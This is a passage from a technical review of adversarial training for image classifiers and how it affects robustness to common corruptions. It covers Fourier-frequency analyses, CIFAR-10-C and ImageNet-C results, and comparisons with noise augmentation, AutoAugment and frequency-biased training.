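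He also linked the two fields through a shared problem in AI safety. A model may contain mechanisms for harmful behaviour that appears only on inputs developers are unlikely to try. Ordinary testing would miss it, but researchers might find it by examining the model's internals or by searching for inputs that trigger it.

Casper doubted that superposition explains adversarial examples, and he did not base this case on it. Networks that learn more features could be more vulnerable simply because an attacker has more features to exploit. He also cited Huang and colleagues, who found deep, narrow networks more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should pack features more tightly. That objection is not decisive, because a deep network can spread its features over more layers.

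Gorton and Lewis reached a similar recommendation from the hypothesis that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. If it is, making networks robust and making them easy to take apart are largely the same goal. They pointed out that some loss of performance would then be unavoidable, since superposition lets a network act like a much larger one. The findings of Bereska and colleagues weaken this argument more than Casper's. If a large network gains features when it is made robust, its features may be harder to list in full, but people could still recognise them.

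In both versions, adversarial training produces a different model, so a circuit found in the robust GPT-2 may not exist in the original. The robust model is also worse at comparing years. The method would therefore suit developers who are willing to deploy the robust model more than auditors who have to examine an existing one. Casper also noted that Engstrom and colleagues had not applied their clearer features to any engineering task. The GPT-2 experiment has the same limitation, since it counts features and edges but doesn't test whether anyone can find a fault in the robust model more quickly.

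## How robust networks respond to high-frequency corruptions

Robustness to ordinary image corruptions is easier to measure than interpretability, because it only requires counting a network's errors on a set of corrupted photographs. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training helps mainly against high-frequency corruptions.

### The Fourier transform of an image

For one colour channel with *M* rows, *N* columns and pixel values *x*(*m*, *n*), the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes the contribution of each striped wave pattern as

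$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the number of times a striped pattern repeats down and across the image. Each *F*(*u*, *v*) is a complex number. Its size, the amplitude, is the strength of the pattern, and its angle, the phase, sets the position of the stripes. The squared amplitude is the pattern's energy. The inverse transform adds the patterns back together to recover the image exactly.

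For example, the four-pixel row (1, 1, 0, 0) has an amplitude of 2 at *u* = 0, which is the uniform background, and √2 at *u* = 1. The row (1, 0, 1, 0) has the same background, but its amplitude is 0 at *u* = 1 and 2 at *u* = 2, the fastest alternation that four pixels can show. The amplitude at *u* = 3 is the same as at *u* = 1, because the amplitude spectrum of any real-valued image is mirror-symmetric. Researchers usually plot the amplitudes as a square map with the background in the centre and finer patterns further out. A low-pass filter sets the outer values to zero and transforms the result back into an image, while a high-pass filter removes the central values instead.

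### Which corruptions are high-frequency

Hendrycks and Dietterich made the benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C by corrupting the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in fixed ways. The 15 main corruptions and four extra ones for validation fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital damage (such as JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity. Researchers normally keep these corruptions out of training, so that the score measures how well a network classifies images with unfamiliar damage.

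To classify a corruption *C*, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image *X* from its corrupted version and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They then measured how much of the difference survives a high-pass filter *H*:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

On CIFAR-10, the filter keeps a 27 by 27 block of the 32 by 32 values, so noise with equal energy at every frequency scores about 0.71. Reducing contrast scores much lower because it moves every pixel towards the average brightness. The difference from the original is then a faint negative of the photograph, with most of its energy in low frequencies.

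Blur is harder to label as high- or low-frequency, because the change it makes can be mostly high-frequency even when the blurred image is mostly low-frequency. Suppose an image has a wide pattern with amplitude 100 and a fine one with amplitude 5, and blurring keeps 98% of the wide pattern but only 10% of the fine one. The amplitudes fall by 2 and 4.5, so 84% of the energy of the change is in the fine pattern. But the blurred image has amplitudes of 98 and 0.5, so almost all of its energy is in the wide pattern.

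Papers differ on whether blur is a high-frequency corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) counts it as one because it weakens edges, and Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) also call Gaussian blur high-frequency in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call it low-frequency in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* and contrast it with Gaussian noise. They use "adversarial" for fine-tuning on blurred or noisy images, so their finding that fine-tuning on blur does not help with noise is not evidence about training against attacks.

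### The Fourier heat map

A corruption mixes many frequencies. To test them one at a time, Yin and colleagues made a Fourier heat map for each network:

1. Choose a position (*i*, *j*) in the spectrum and build the striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ that has energy only there and at the mirror-image position. Scale it to an L2 length of 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed strength *v* and, at random, by *r* = 1 or −1. Add it to a test image, separately for each colour channel, to get $X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
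3. Do this for many test images and record the network's error rate.
4. Colour the point (*i*, *j*) on the map according to that error rate.
5. Repeat for every other position.

On CIFAR-10 they used *v* = 4 and 1,000 images. In a channel of 32 by 32 pixels, a length of 4 means a typical change of 0.125 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the stripes plainly visible and much stronger than the usual attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The map shows a network's average response to a given pattern, not whether an attacker could fool the network.

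The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the very lowest. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise had a pattern of errors similar to that of the adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues checked these results using random noise of length 8, filtered to different frequency bands. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two. When it contained only high frequencies, the standard network had a much higher error rate than the others.

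These tests show a correlation between training method and frequency, so the researchers also imposed a frequency bias directly, by putting a low-pass filter in front of an ordinary network and testing it on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on fog fell from 90% to 82% and on reduced contrast from 82% to 69%. Removing fine detail from the input therefore gives an ordinary network roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a robust one. The match is weaker for noise. On speckle noise the filter raised accuracy only from 70% to 75%, compared with 82% for adversarial training, perhaps because noise also has energy at the frequencies the filter lets through.

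A bias toward high frequencies has the opposite effect. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that when one-step adversarial training included a term favouring high frequencies, accuracy fell on impulse and Gaussian noise and rose on fog and contrast.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues compared one standard and one adversarially trained Wide ResNet on 15 corruptions, averaging over the five severities. The last column shows the robust network's error rate divided by the standard network's.

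| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 87.25% | 3.41 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 0.46 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 0.53 |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | 0.55 |
| Speckle noise | 70.41% | 81.83% | 0.61 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 0.66 |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 68.81% | 0.68 |
| JPEG compression | 80.09% | 85.41% | 0.73 |
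| Zoom blur | 80.46% | 82.79% | 0.88 |
| Motion blur | 80.79% | 80.45% | 1.02 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56% | 83.55% | 1.07 |
| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | 1.17 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 1.30 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.00% | 81.75% | 1.30 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 2.55 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 2.73 |

Adversarial training helped on eight corruptions and hurt on seven. It helped on all three kinds of noise, but on only three of the five kinds of blur. The gains were large where the standard network did badly. On glass blur, the robust network made fewer than half as many errors as the standard one.

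The losses look different when clean accuracy is taken into account, because the robust network is already nine points less accurate than the standard network on undamaged images. Changing the brightness lowered its accuracy by another 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the standard network, so its poor result on brightness comes almost entirely from its lower clean accuracy. Reducing the contrast lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points and the standard network's by 14.0. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions that lowered the robust network's accuracy more, by 14.6 points against 6.3. This comparison favours the less accurate network, which has less accuracy to lose. It still suggests that, on CIFAR-10, fog provides most of the evidence for a specific weakness at low frequencies, and that the other losses mostly reflect the general drop in accuracy from adversarial training.

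The loss on contrast also varies between experiments. Yin and colleagues found an average loss of five points, but they also quote a far larger fall, from 85.66% to 55.29%, which Ford and colleagues had earlier reported at the highest severity.

### Why the average improved and mCE got worse

Over all 15 corruptions, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%. By the usual summary measure, mean corruption error (mCE), it made the network worse, from 100 to 108. If $E_{k,s}(f)$ is the error rate of network *f* on corruption *k* at severity *s*, and $f_0$ is the baseline network, then

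$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{100}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

The baseline here is the standard network, so it scores 100 by definition. With the robust network, the average error rate on speckle noise fell from 29.59% to 18.17%, a ratio of 0.61. It rose from 10.03% to 27.37% on fog, a ratio of 2.73, and from 5.07% to 12.95% on brightness, a ratio of 2.55. Per hundred images, the robust network made 11 fewer errors with speckle noise and 8 more with changed brightness. But the brightness result raises the mCE four times as much as the speckle noise result lowers it, because the standard network made far fewer errors on brightness.

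The average of the 15 ratios is 1.08. Excluding fog and brightness lowers it to 0.84, which is also the ratio of the two networks' average error rates over the whole benchmark. A corruption too weak to affect either network's error rate would have the same ratio as clean images, 3.41, so the measure especially penalizes networks that lose accuracy on clean images.

Both summaries are valid. Average accuracy measures how often the network would be right if every corruption were equally common. The mCE measures how its errors compare with the baseline's on a typical corruption, and it gives the same weight to a doubling of a small error rate as to a doubling of a large one. For the claim about high frequencies, the accuracies on individual corruptions are more informative than either summary.

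### ImageNet, transformers and newer networks

The ImageNet experiments of Yin and colleagues included training with Gaussian noise but no adversarially trained network. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, filled this gap with a measure that needs no striped patterns. They took the Fourier transform ĝ of the loss gradient, averaged over the colour channels, and computed the share of its energy at each distance *k* from the centre of the spectrum:

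$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|\hat g(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|\hat g(u,v)|^2}$$

They proved that, with suitable scaling, the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. $P_k$ therefore measures how strongly the loss responds to tiny changes in each frequency band.

Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets, and on ImageNet this held for several architectures, so the bias is well replicated. Training with Gaussian noise shifted sensitivity only slightly.

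The accuracies replicate less well. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them at the second-lowest severity. They also trained a network on unaltered images with a penalty on the gradient's energy outside the lowest third of the main frequency range, $\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$, where *N* is the height of the image. These are some of the results, with λ = 1:

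| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Low-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| Defocus blur | 59.2% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| Glass blur | 68.8% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| Pixelation | 82.1% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| JPEG compression | 74.1% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| Snow | 46.8% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Contrast | 40.9% | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| Fog | 44.6% | 13.7% | 46.7% |

Fog, a low-frequency corruption, reduced the robust network's accuracy to 13.7%, when guessing would give 4%. This loss is far too large to be explained by the network's lower clean accuracy. But the expected gains at high frequencies are mostly missing. Of the 12 corruptions tested, adversarial training helped only with JPEG compression and snow, and not with any of the four kinds of blur. The published comparison doesn't include noise, which is where adversarial training helped most consistently on CIFAR-10.

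A further test by Krishnamachari and colleagues helps explain the result for blur. When they removed all but the lowest frequencies from the ImageNet photographs, the standard and robust networks both fell to 54% accuracy. A similarly drastic filter on CIFAR-10 left the standard network with 18.6% accuracy and the robust one with 67.5%. So on the larger ImageNet images, the robust network still needed fine detail, even though its gradients favoured low frequencies. Such gradients therefore don't reliably show how accurate a network will be without fine detail. The low-frequency penalty did reduce the network's dependence on fine detail, and it improved accuracy on blur without reducing it on fog or contrast.

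Most newer work on robust networks reports only an average over the corruptions. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five variants of adversarial training in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. The variants include TRADES and MART, which are widely used and change the loss; AT-HE, which also normalises features and class weights; and their own method, Adv-DPNP, which gives each class a reference point in the network's representation.

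| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 76.73% |
| PGD training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 76.16% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 73.84% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 73.20% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 69.04% |

The five networks rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones, but in a different order under attack, where their accuracies hardly differ. Once a network has some robustness, clean accuracy therefore seems to matter more for handling ordinary corruptions than a little extra resistance to attacks, though five networks are too few to establish this. The comparison on CIFAR-10-C also includes no standard network, so its averages don't show whether adversarial training helped. Those averages cover 19 corruptions, while Yin and colleagues used 15.

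If clean accuracy matters this much, recent progress should improve results on corruptions. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding 50 million images from a diffusion model to the training data. They also aligned the classifier's internal representations with those of the diffusion model. The classifier reached 95.13% accuracy on clean images and 72.03% under AutoAttack, while Yin and colleagues' robust network reached 87.25% on clean images. On ImageNet, a transformer trained in the same way reached 76.86% on clean images and 55.53% under AutoAttack. With a clean error rate near 5% instead of 13%, the ratios for mild corruptions such as brightness would probably fall a good deal, but it is harder to predict whether fog would still cause a large loss.

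### The frequencies that attacks use

Yin and colleagues also ran PGD on every test image, subtracted the clean image from the attacked one, and averaged the spectra of the differences over the attacks that succeeded. Attacks on the standard network spread their energy almost evenly over all frequencies, so they had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Attacks on the robust network had most of their energy in low frequencies, much as photographs do.

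PGD follows the loss gradient, so its attacks should use the frequencies the network is sensitive to. Krishnamachari and colleagues confirmed this by training networks to be sensitive to a chosen frequency band. When a network relied on middle frequencies, attacks on it had most of their energy in that band. The frequencies of adversarial perturbations therefore depend on the network being attacked.

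Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, measured which frequencies make an attack succeed. They passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through low-pass filters of increasing width. With standard convolutional networks, accuracy first rose to about 40% as more of the picture became visible, then fell to zero as the filter let in the attack's higher frequencies. With robust networks, accuracy did not fall suddenly. In another experiment, they combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and the reverse. The attack's middle and high frequencies caused the errors in a standard ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused them in an adversarially trained one.

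Chen and colleagues also found that images altered to fool a robust network contain more high-frequency energy than natural images, though less than images altered to fool a standard network. This can be consistent with the natural-looking spectrum that Yin and colleagues reported, because Chen and colleagues compared whole images on a logarithmic scale. Photographs have so little energy at high frequencies that even a weak addition there noticeably raises the ratio of the altered image's energy to the original's.

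Chen and colleagues suggested that filtering out the finer details of an image can make a convolutional network less vulnerable. Yin and colleagues expected this defence to fail, because a standard network is sensitive at nearly all frequencies and an attacker who knows about the filter can use the frequencies it lets through. This objection is strong on CIFAR-10 but weaker on ImageNet, where Sharma and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks restricted to low frequencies did not easily fool standard networks.

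Architecture also matters. Chen and colleagues found that even the low and middle frequencies of an attack harmed standard transformers on CIFAR-10. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a standard transformer on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Because the datasets and methods differ, these results don't give a single frequency profile for transformers. They also don't show how adversarial training affects transformers.

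Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of a diffusion model, without adversarial training, and attacked it with PGD. The attacks contained little high-frequency energy, like attacks on robust networks, probably because diffusion models learn from noisy images. The classifier resisted small attacks better than a standard network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one, so a low-frequency bias is not enough for strong robustness.

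### Could low frequencies explain the readable gradients?

Yin and colleagues suggested that the low-frequency bias might also explain why robust networks have readable gradients. Some feature visualisation methods deliberately favour low frequencies to produce pictures that people can interpret, and a robust network's gradients might have this bias already. They did not test this idea, but if it is right, the two benefits of adversarial training have a common cause.

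Measurements by Krishnamachari and colleagues show that the gradients of robust networks favour low frequencies. Their low-frequency penalty could help test whether this makes the gradients readable. The penalty produces low-frequency gradients without any attacks during training, so a study could ask people to identify classes from those gradients and compare their answers with those for standard and robust networks. The study would need two controls. Blurring a standard network's gradients would show whether low frequencies are enough to make them readable. Removing the lowest frequencies from a robust network's gradients would show whether those frequencies are necessary, which is doubtful because these gradients follow edges, and sharp edges contain high frequencies.

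Some existing evidence supports the idea. The low-frequency penalty reproduces one feature of robust networks, their reliance on large-scale structure. When Krishnamachari and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 images into four pieces and shuffled the pieces, a standard ResNet-50 kept 66.5% accuracy, a robust one 45.2% and one with the penalty 43.2%.

Other findings suggest that a preference for low frequencies does not fully explain the benefits of adversarial training. Standard networks trained on SVHN already favour low frequencies, yet adversarial training still improved the gradients on that dataset in retraining tests by Shah and colleagues. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that training on stylised images also shifts a network's sensitivity towards lower frequencies. But in metamer experiments by Feather and colleagues, neither this training nor a smoothness constraint matched adversarial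 training.

None of these is a direct test, because marking informative pixels and producing recognisable metamers are not the same as having a readable gradient. Together, they make it likely that the bias contributes to readability but doesn't fully explain it.

If the two benefits had a common cause, they should also occur together, but Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a model's metamers are and its accuracy on ImageNet-C. However, they averaged accuracy over the whole benchmark, and a low-frequency bias should help with noise and hurt with fog, so the two effects could cancel. Correlating recognisability with accuracy on noise alone would be a fairer test.

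## Losses at low frequencies and how to reduce them

Fog lowers the accuracy of robust networks far more than that of standard ones, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Yin and colleagues hypothesized that gains at high frequencies tend to come with losses at low ones because natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies, which makes it easier for a network to learn to ignore fine detail than coarse structure.

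### Why fine detail is cheaper to ignore

If an image has a wide pattern of amplitude 100 and a fine one of amplitude 5, an attacker who can change either amplitude by 10 can erase or reverse the fine pattern, but can weaken the wide one by only a tenth. A network trained against this attacker does best to ignore the fine pattern and rely on the wide one. If fog then changes the wide pattern by 60, the network has no other pattern to use, while a standard network that used both can still use the fine one.

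To become robust to fog in the same way, a network would have to ignore the wide pattern, and ignoring low frequencies reduces accuracy more for each frequency removed. The filter experiments of Yin and colleagues on ImageNet give an idea of the difference. They trained one network behind a low-pass filter that kept only 45 by 45 of the 224 by 224 frequencies, about 4%. Its accuracy on clean images was 70.8%, compared with 76.2% without the filter. Another network had a high-pass filter that removed less than 1% of the frequencies, including the average brightness, and its accuracy still fell to 75.0%. The comparison is slightly inexact because the high-pass filter also removed some fine stripes, those that run exactly horizontally or vertically.

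High frequencies also carry a lot of information about a photograph's content, even though they have little energy. Energy matters in adversarial training because the perturbation budget limits the size of a change in pixel values, whatever its frequency.

### Training on noise with fog's spectrum

Training on Gaussian noise makes a network more robust to high-frequency corruptions, so training on low-frequency noise might be expected to help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, then generated random noise with the same typical strength at each frequency. They added this "fog noise" to the training images and tested the network on real fog, meaning the fog corruption in the benchmark:

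| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The training made the network less accurate at every severity of fog. The gap grew from 5 points in the lightest fog to 28 in the heaviest, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain it. The heat map showed that the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, as intended, but this robustness didn't carry over to fog.

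Yin and colleagues attributed the failure to the same asymmetry, since low frequencies contain too much of the image's information for a network to ignore them. Another possible reason is that fog noise resembles fog only in its average strength at each frequency. The noise is as likely to darken a region as to lighten it, and its frequencies vary independently, whereas fog lightens the image, lowers its contrast, and has frequencies that combine into a cloudy veil.

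The frequency account therefore describes fairly well which corruptions a robust network handles, but one can't use it to choose training data. Training on other corruptions also helps little with fog. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the corruptions they could apply during training, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on glass blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

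### Changing the frequency bias directly

Adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once, so a comparison with a standard network can't isolate the effect of frequency. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022), Chan, Ong and Tan changed the bias through the training objective. They took the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, which they call the Jacobian, and computed a score for each row and column of the spectrum. For amplitudes $M_1,\dots,M_l$, from the lowest frequency to the highest, the score is

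$$B = \prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

where the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. Amplitudes of 4, 2 and 1 have the exponents 1, 0 and −1, so they score 4. In the reverse order they score ¼. Doubling all three changes nothing, so the score measures the balance between frequencies and not the size of the gradient. The researchers added up the scores and rewarded a high total during training to favour low frequencies, or a low total to favour high ones.

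They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10-C, using a budget of 8/255 for all adversarial training:

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 48.7% | 56.5% |
| Standard, low frequencies favoured | 93.1% | 86.6% | 73.5% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| One-step adversarial, high frequencies favoured | 83.2% | 67.2% | 50.9% | 62.9% | 57.7% |
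| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| One-step adversarial, low frequencies favoured | 79.9% | 56.6% | 42.0% | 76.6% | 71.6% |
| PGD adversarial | 79.3% | 56.4% | 41.2% | 75.2% | 71.6% |

Among the one-step networks, favouring low frequencies improved accuracy on noise and reduced it on fog and contrast, while favouring high frequencies did the opposite. But some of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. On fog, for example, the first two one-step networks differed by 4 points, and each varied by about 4 points between runs.

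The term that favours low frequencies changed the network's adversarial robustness as well as its frequency bias, and either change could have affected the results on corruptions. Ordinary one-step training had failed, leaving a network with 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Adding the term raised this to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% that PGD training achieved. The term also made the one-step network's gradients visibly clearer. This fits the idea that low frequencies help to make gradients readable, but greater robustness could have had the same effect.

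The two networks trained without attacks allow a cleaner comparison, since neither had any resistance to PGD. Favouring low frequencies improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by almost 6 points, lowered it on contrast by less than 2, and left it about the same on fog and clean images. Accuracy rose on 14 of the 19 corruptions. A mild bias towards low frequencies can thus improve accuracy on noise with little loss elsewhere. When Chan and colleagues made the bias stronger, overall performance got worse.

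The preprint *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a ResNet-18 trained to respond more to low frequencies. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by 0.3 points, but accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% on fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% on contrast.

Another approach is to remove low frequencies from the input so that the network relies more on high ones. Yin and colleagues' high-pass filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter slightly reduced accuracy even on fog. Şirin and colleagues found larger effects in tasks where texture identifies the class. Networks for these tasks relied on low-frequency shortcuts, and the lightest level of fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing low frequencies improved it by up to 40%. Yin and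 colleagues didn't test their filter on adversarially trained networks, where low-frequency losses are greatest.

### Attacks at low and middle frequencies

Robust networks also lose accuracy under attack, mostly because of the attack's low and middle frequencies. When Chen and colleagues kept only the lowest frequencies in the images, standard convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well, because the filtering had removed the harmful part of the attack. Robust networks were still less accurate on the attacked images.

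The study concluded that further work on robust networks should focus on low and middle frequencies. That seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks. The study included no adversarially trained transformers.

According to Chan and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarially trained networks were no better than standard ones at resisting attacks restricted to low frequencies. If so, part of the robustness measured with ordinary attacks applies only to changes in fine detail.

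### Comparison with noise, AutoAugment and a simple filter

Someone who cares only about ordinary corruptions can use methods that take less compute than adversarial training. Yin and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10-C. They trained one network on images with Gaussian noise and another with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on clean images. They removed the brightness and contrast transformations from AutoAugment because the benchmark tests both.

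| Training | Clean | Average on corruptions | mCE | Speckle noise | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 77% | 100 | 70.4% | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81% | 108 | 81.8% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 83% | 98 | 91.7% | 57.0% | 71.9% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 83% | 89 | 75.0% | 69.2% | 81.9% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86% | 64 | 81.3% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

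Adversarial training had the worst mCE and the lowest clean accuracy. Even a network with a fixed low-pass filter in front did better on both summary measures, mainly because of its results on blur and pixelation. Gaussian noise gave the best results on speckle noise but lost 25 points on contrast, much more than adversarial training did.

AutoAugment was the only method that avoided the trade-off on this benchmark. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where it lost about two points. On ImageNet it also had the highest average accuracy, 58.8% against 57.4% for Gaussian noise augmentation and 50.9% for the standard network, and it improved accuracy on fog, where Gaussian noise augmentation reduced it. AutoAugment probably helps with so many corruptions because its transformations alter images in many different ways, and no single kind of feature survives them all. But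 Yin and colleagues found frequencies at which it did worse than the standard network, so a benchmark with different corruptions might have revealed new weaknesses.

None of this makes AutoAugment a substitute for adversarial training against an attacker. The comparison concerns only the side benefit.

### Tuning the budget

The adversarially trained networks in these comparisons used budgets chosen for resisting attacks, which may not be the best budgets for corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, noted that the literature had reached no consensus on whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. They found that it is a strong baseline when the budget is well chosen, improving both accuracy on corrupted images and calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is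 right.

This could explain much of the disagreement. The PGD-trained network of Chan and colleagues lost 14 points of clean accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and had an mCE of 136. Aggarwal and colleagues measured no loss of clean accuracy at 1/255, although their standard network was rather weak. A smaller budget should therefore help with mild corruptions, but we can't tell from an average over all corruptions whether it also prevents the loss on fog.

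Kireev and colleagues also explained why adversarial training can do better than simple Gaussian noise. A network trained on noise of one fixed strength may adapt to that particular strength, which considerably reduces its accuracy on corruptions. They called this σ-overfitting, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Yin and colleagues instead drew the strength at random between zero and a maximum for each batch of images, which may be why their noise-trained network did better than their adversarially trained one.

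Kireev and colleagues then replaced the usual norm with a perceptual distance, which estimates how different two images look. The L2 norm treats a change of a given length as equally large in a smooth sky and in grass, where people would hardly notice it, while a perceptual distance can treat the two differently. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, this improved on norm-based adversarial training. They also combined it with four other methods, including AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, and training on stylised images. The gains added up, and the combinations achieved the best results on common corruptions at the time. Adversarial training with a suitable budget therefore seems more useful alongside varied training images than as a replacement for them.

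### Worst-case training and fixed corruptions

Papers on corruptions use the word "adversarial" for quite different procedures. If *C* is a corruption, *L* the loss and θ the network's weights, training on random corruptions and training on the worst corruption aim for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[L(\theta, C(x), y)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\; \max_{C}\; L(\theta, C(x), y)$$

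In the first case, the network trains on corruptions chosen in advance, while in the second, an algorithm searches for the corruption that currently hurts its performance most. Ordinary adversarial training is the second case, with *C* restricted to small changes in pixel values.

The fine-tuning that Gao and colleagues called adversarial belongs to the first kind. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a fixed amount of Gaussian blur or noise. With the strongest blur, accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. Accuracy on noisy images and on clean images hardly changed. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the transformer before and after fine-tuning, and compared the features active for each image with those active for its blurred copy. The two sets were about as similar after fine-tuning as before, so the network's features had probably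 changed little.

Worst-case training behaves quite differently. It usually lowers clean accuracy and affects corruptions that the network never saw in training, for better or worse.

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. Their method passes each image through a network that transforms images and searches for changes to that network's parameters that make the output hard to classify. The resulting worst-case changes can look more like ordinary corruptions than like pixel-level attacks. They reported the best average results on CIFAR-10-C at the time, and better resistance to norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that the choice of permitted changes causes at least part of the losses, and that searching for the worst case is not in itself the problem.

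### Wavelets and coarse-to-fine training

A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from fine detail in an image or a layer's activations, much as a Fourier transform does, but it also records where each detail is. The preprint *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (Yan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) added such a transform near the end of a Wide ResNet to balance low and high frequencies. The transform splits the activations into one coarse part and three parts with horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, and the network then averages the four.

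With the Haar wavelet, their default, this average turns out to be very simple. For a 2 by 2 block with the values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, it is

$$\frac14\left(\frac{a+b+c+d}{2}+\frac{a+b-c-d}{2}+\frac{a-b+c-d}{2}+\frac{a-b-c+d}{2}\right)=\frac{a}{2}$$

The operation keeps one value out of four and halves it. That is ordinary subsampling, which doesn't favour low frequencies, so any benefit probably has a different cause from the one proposed.

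Adding the wavelet step to an adversarially trained Wide ResNet raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.6 points, depending on the attack. On an ordinary ResNet, it lowered accuracy under two of four attacks. Yan and colleagues' Fourier heat map shows that their network made fewer errors at low frequencies than another adversarially trained network. They didn't test it on fog or any other benchmark corruption, and the fog-noise experiment shows that a better heat map at low frequencies doesn't guarantee better results on fog.

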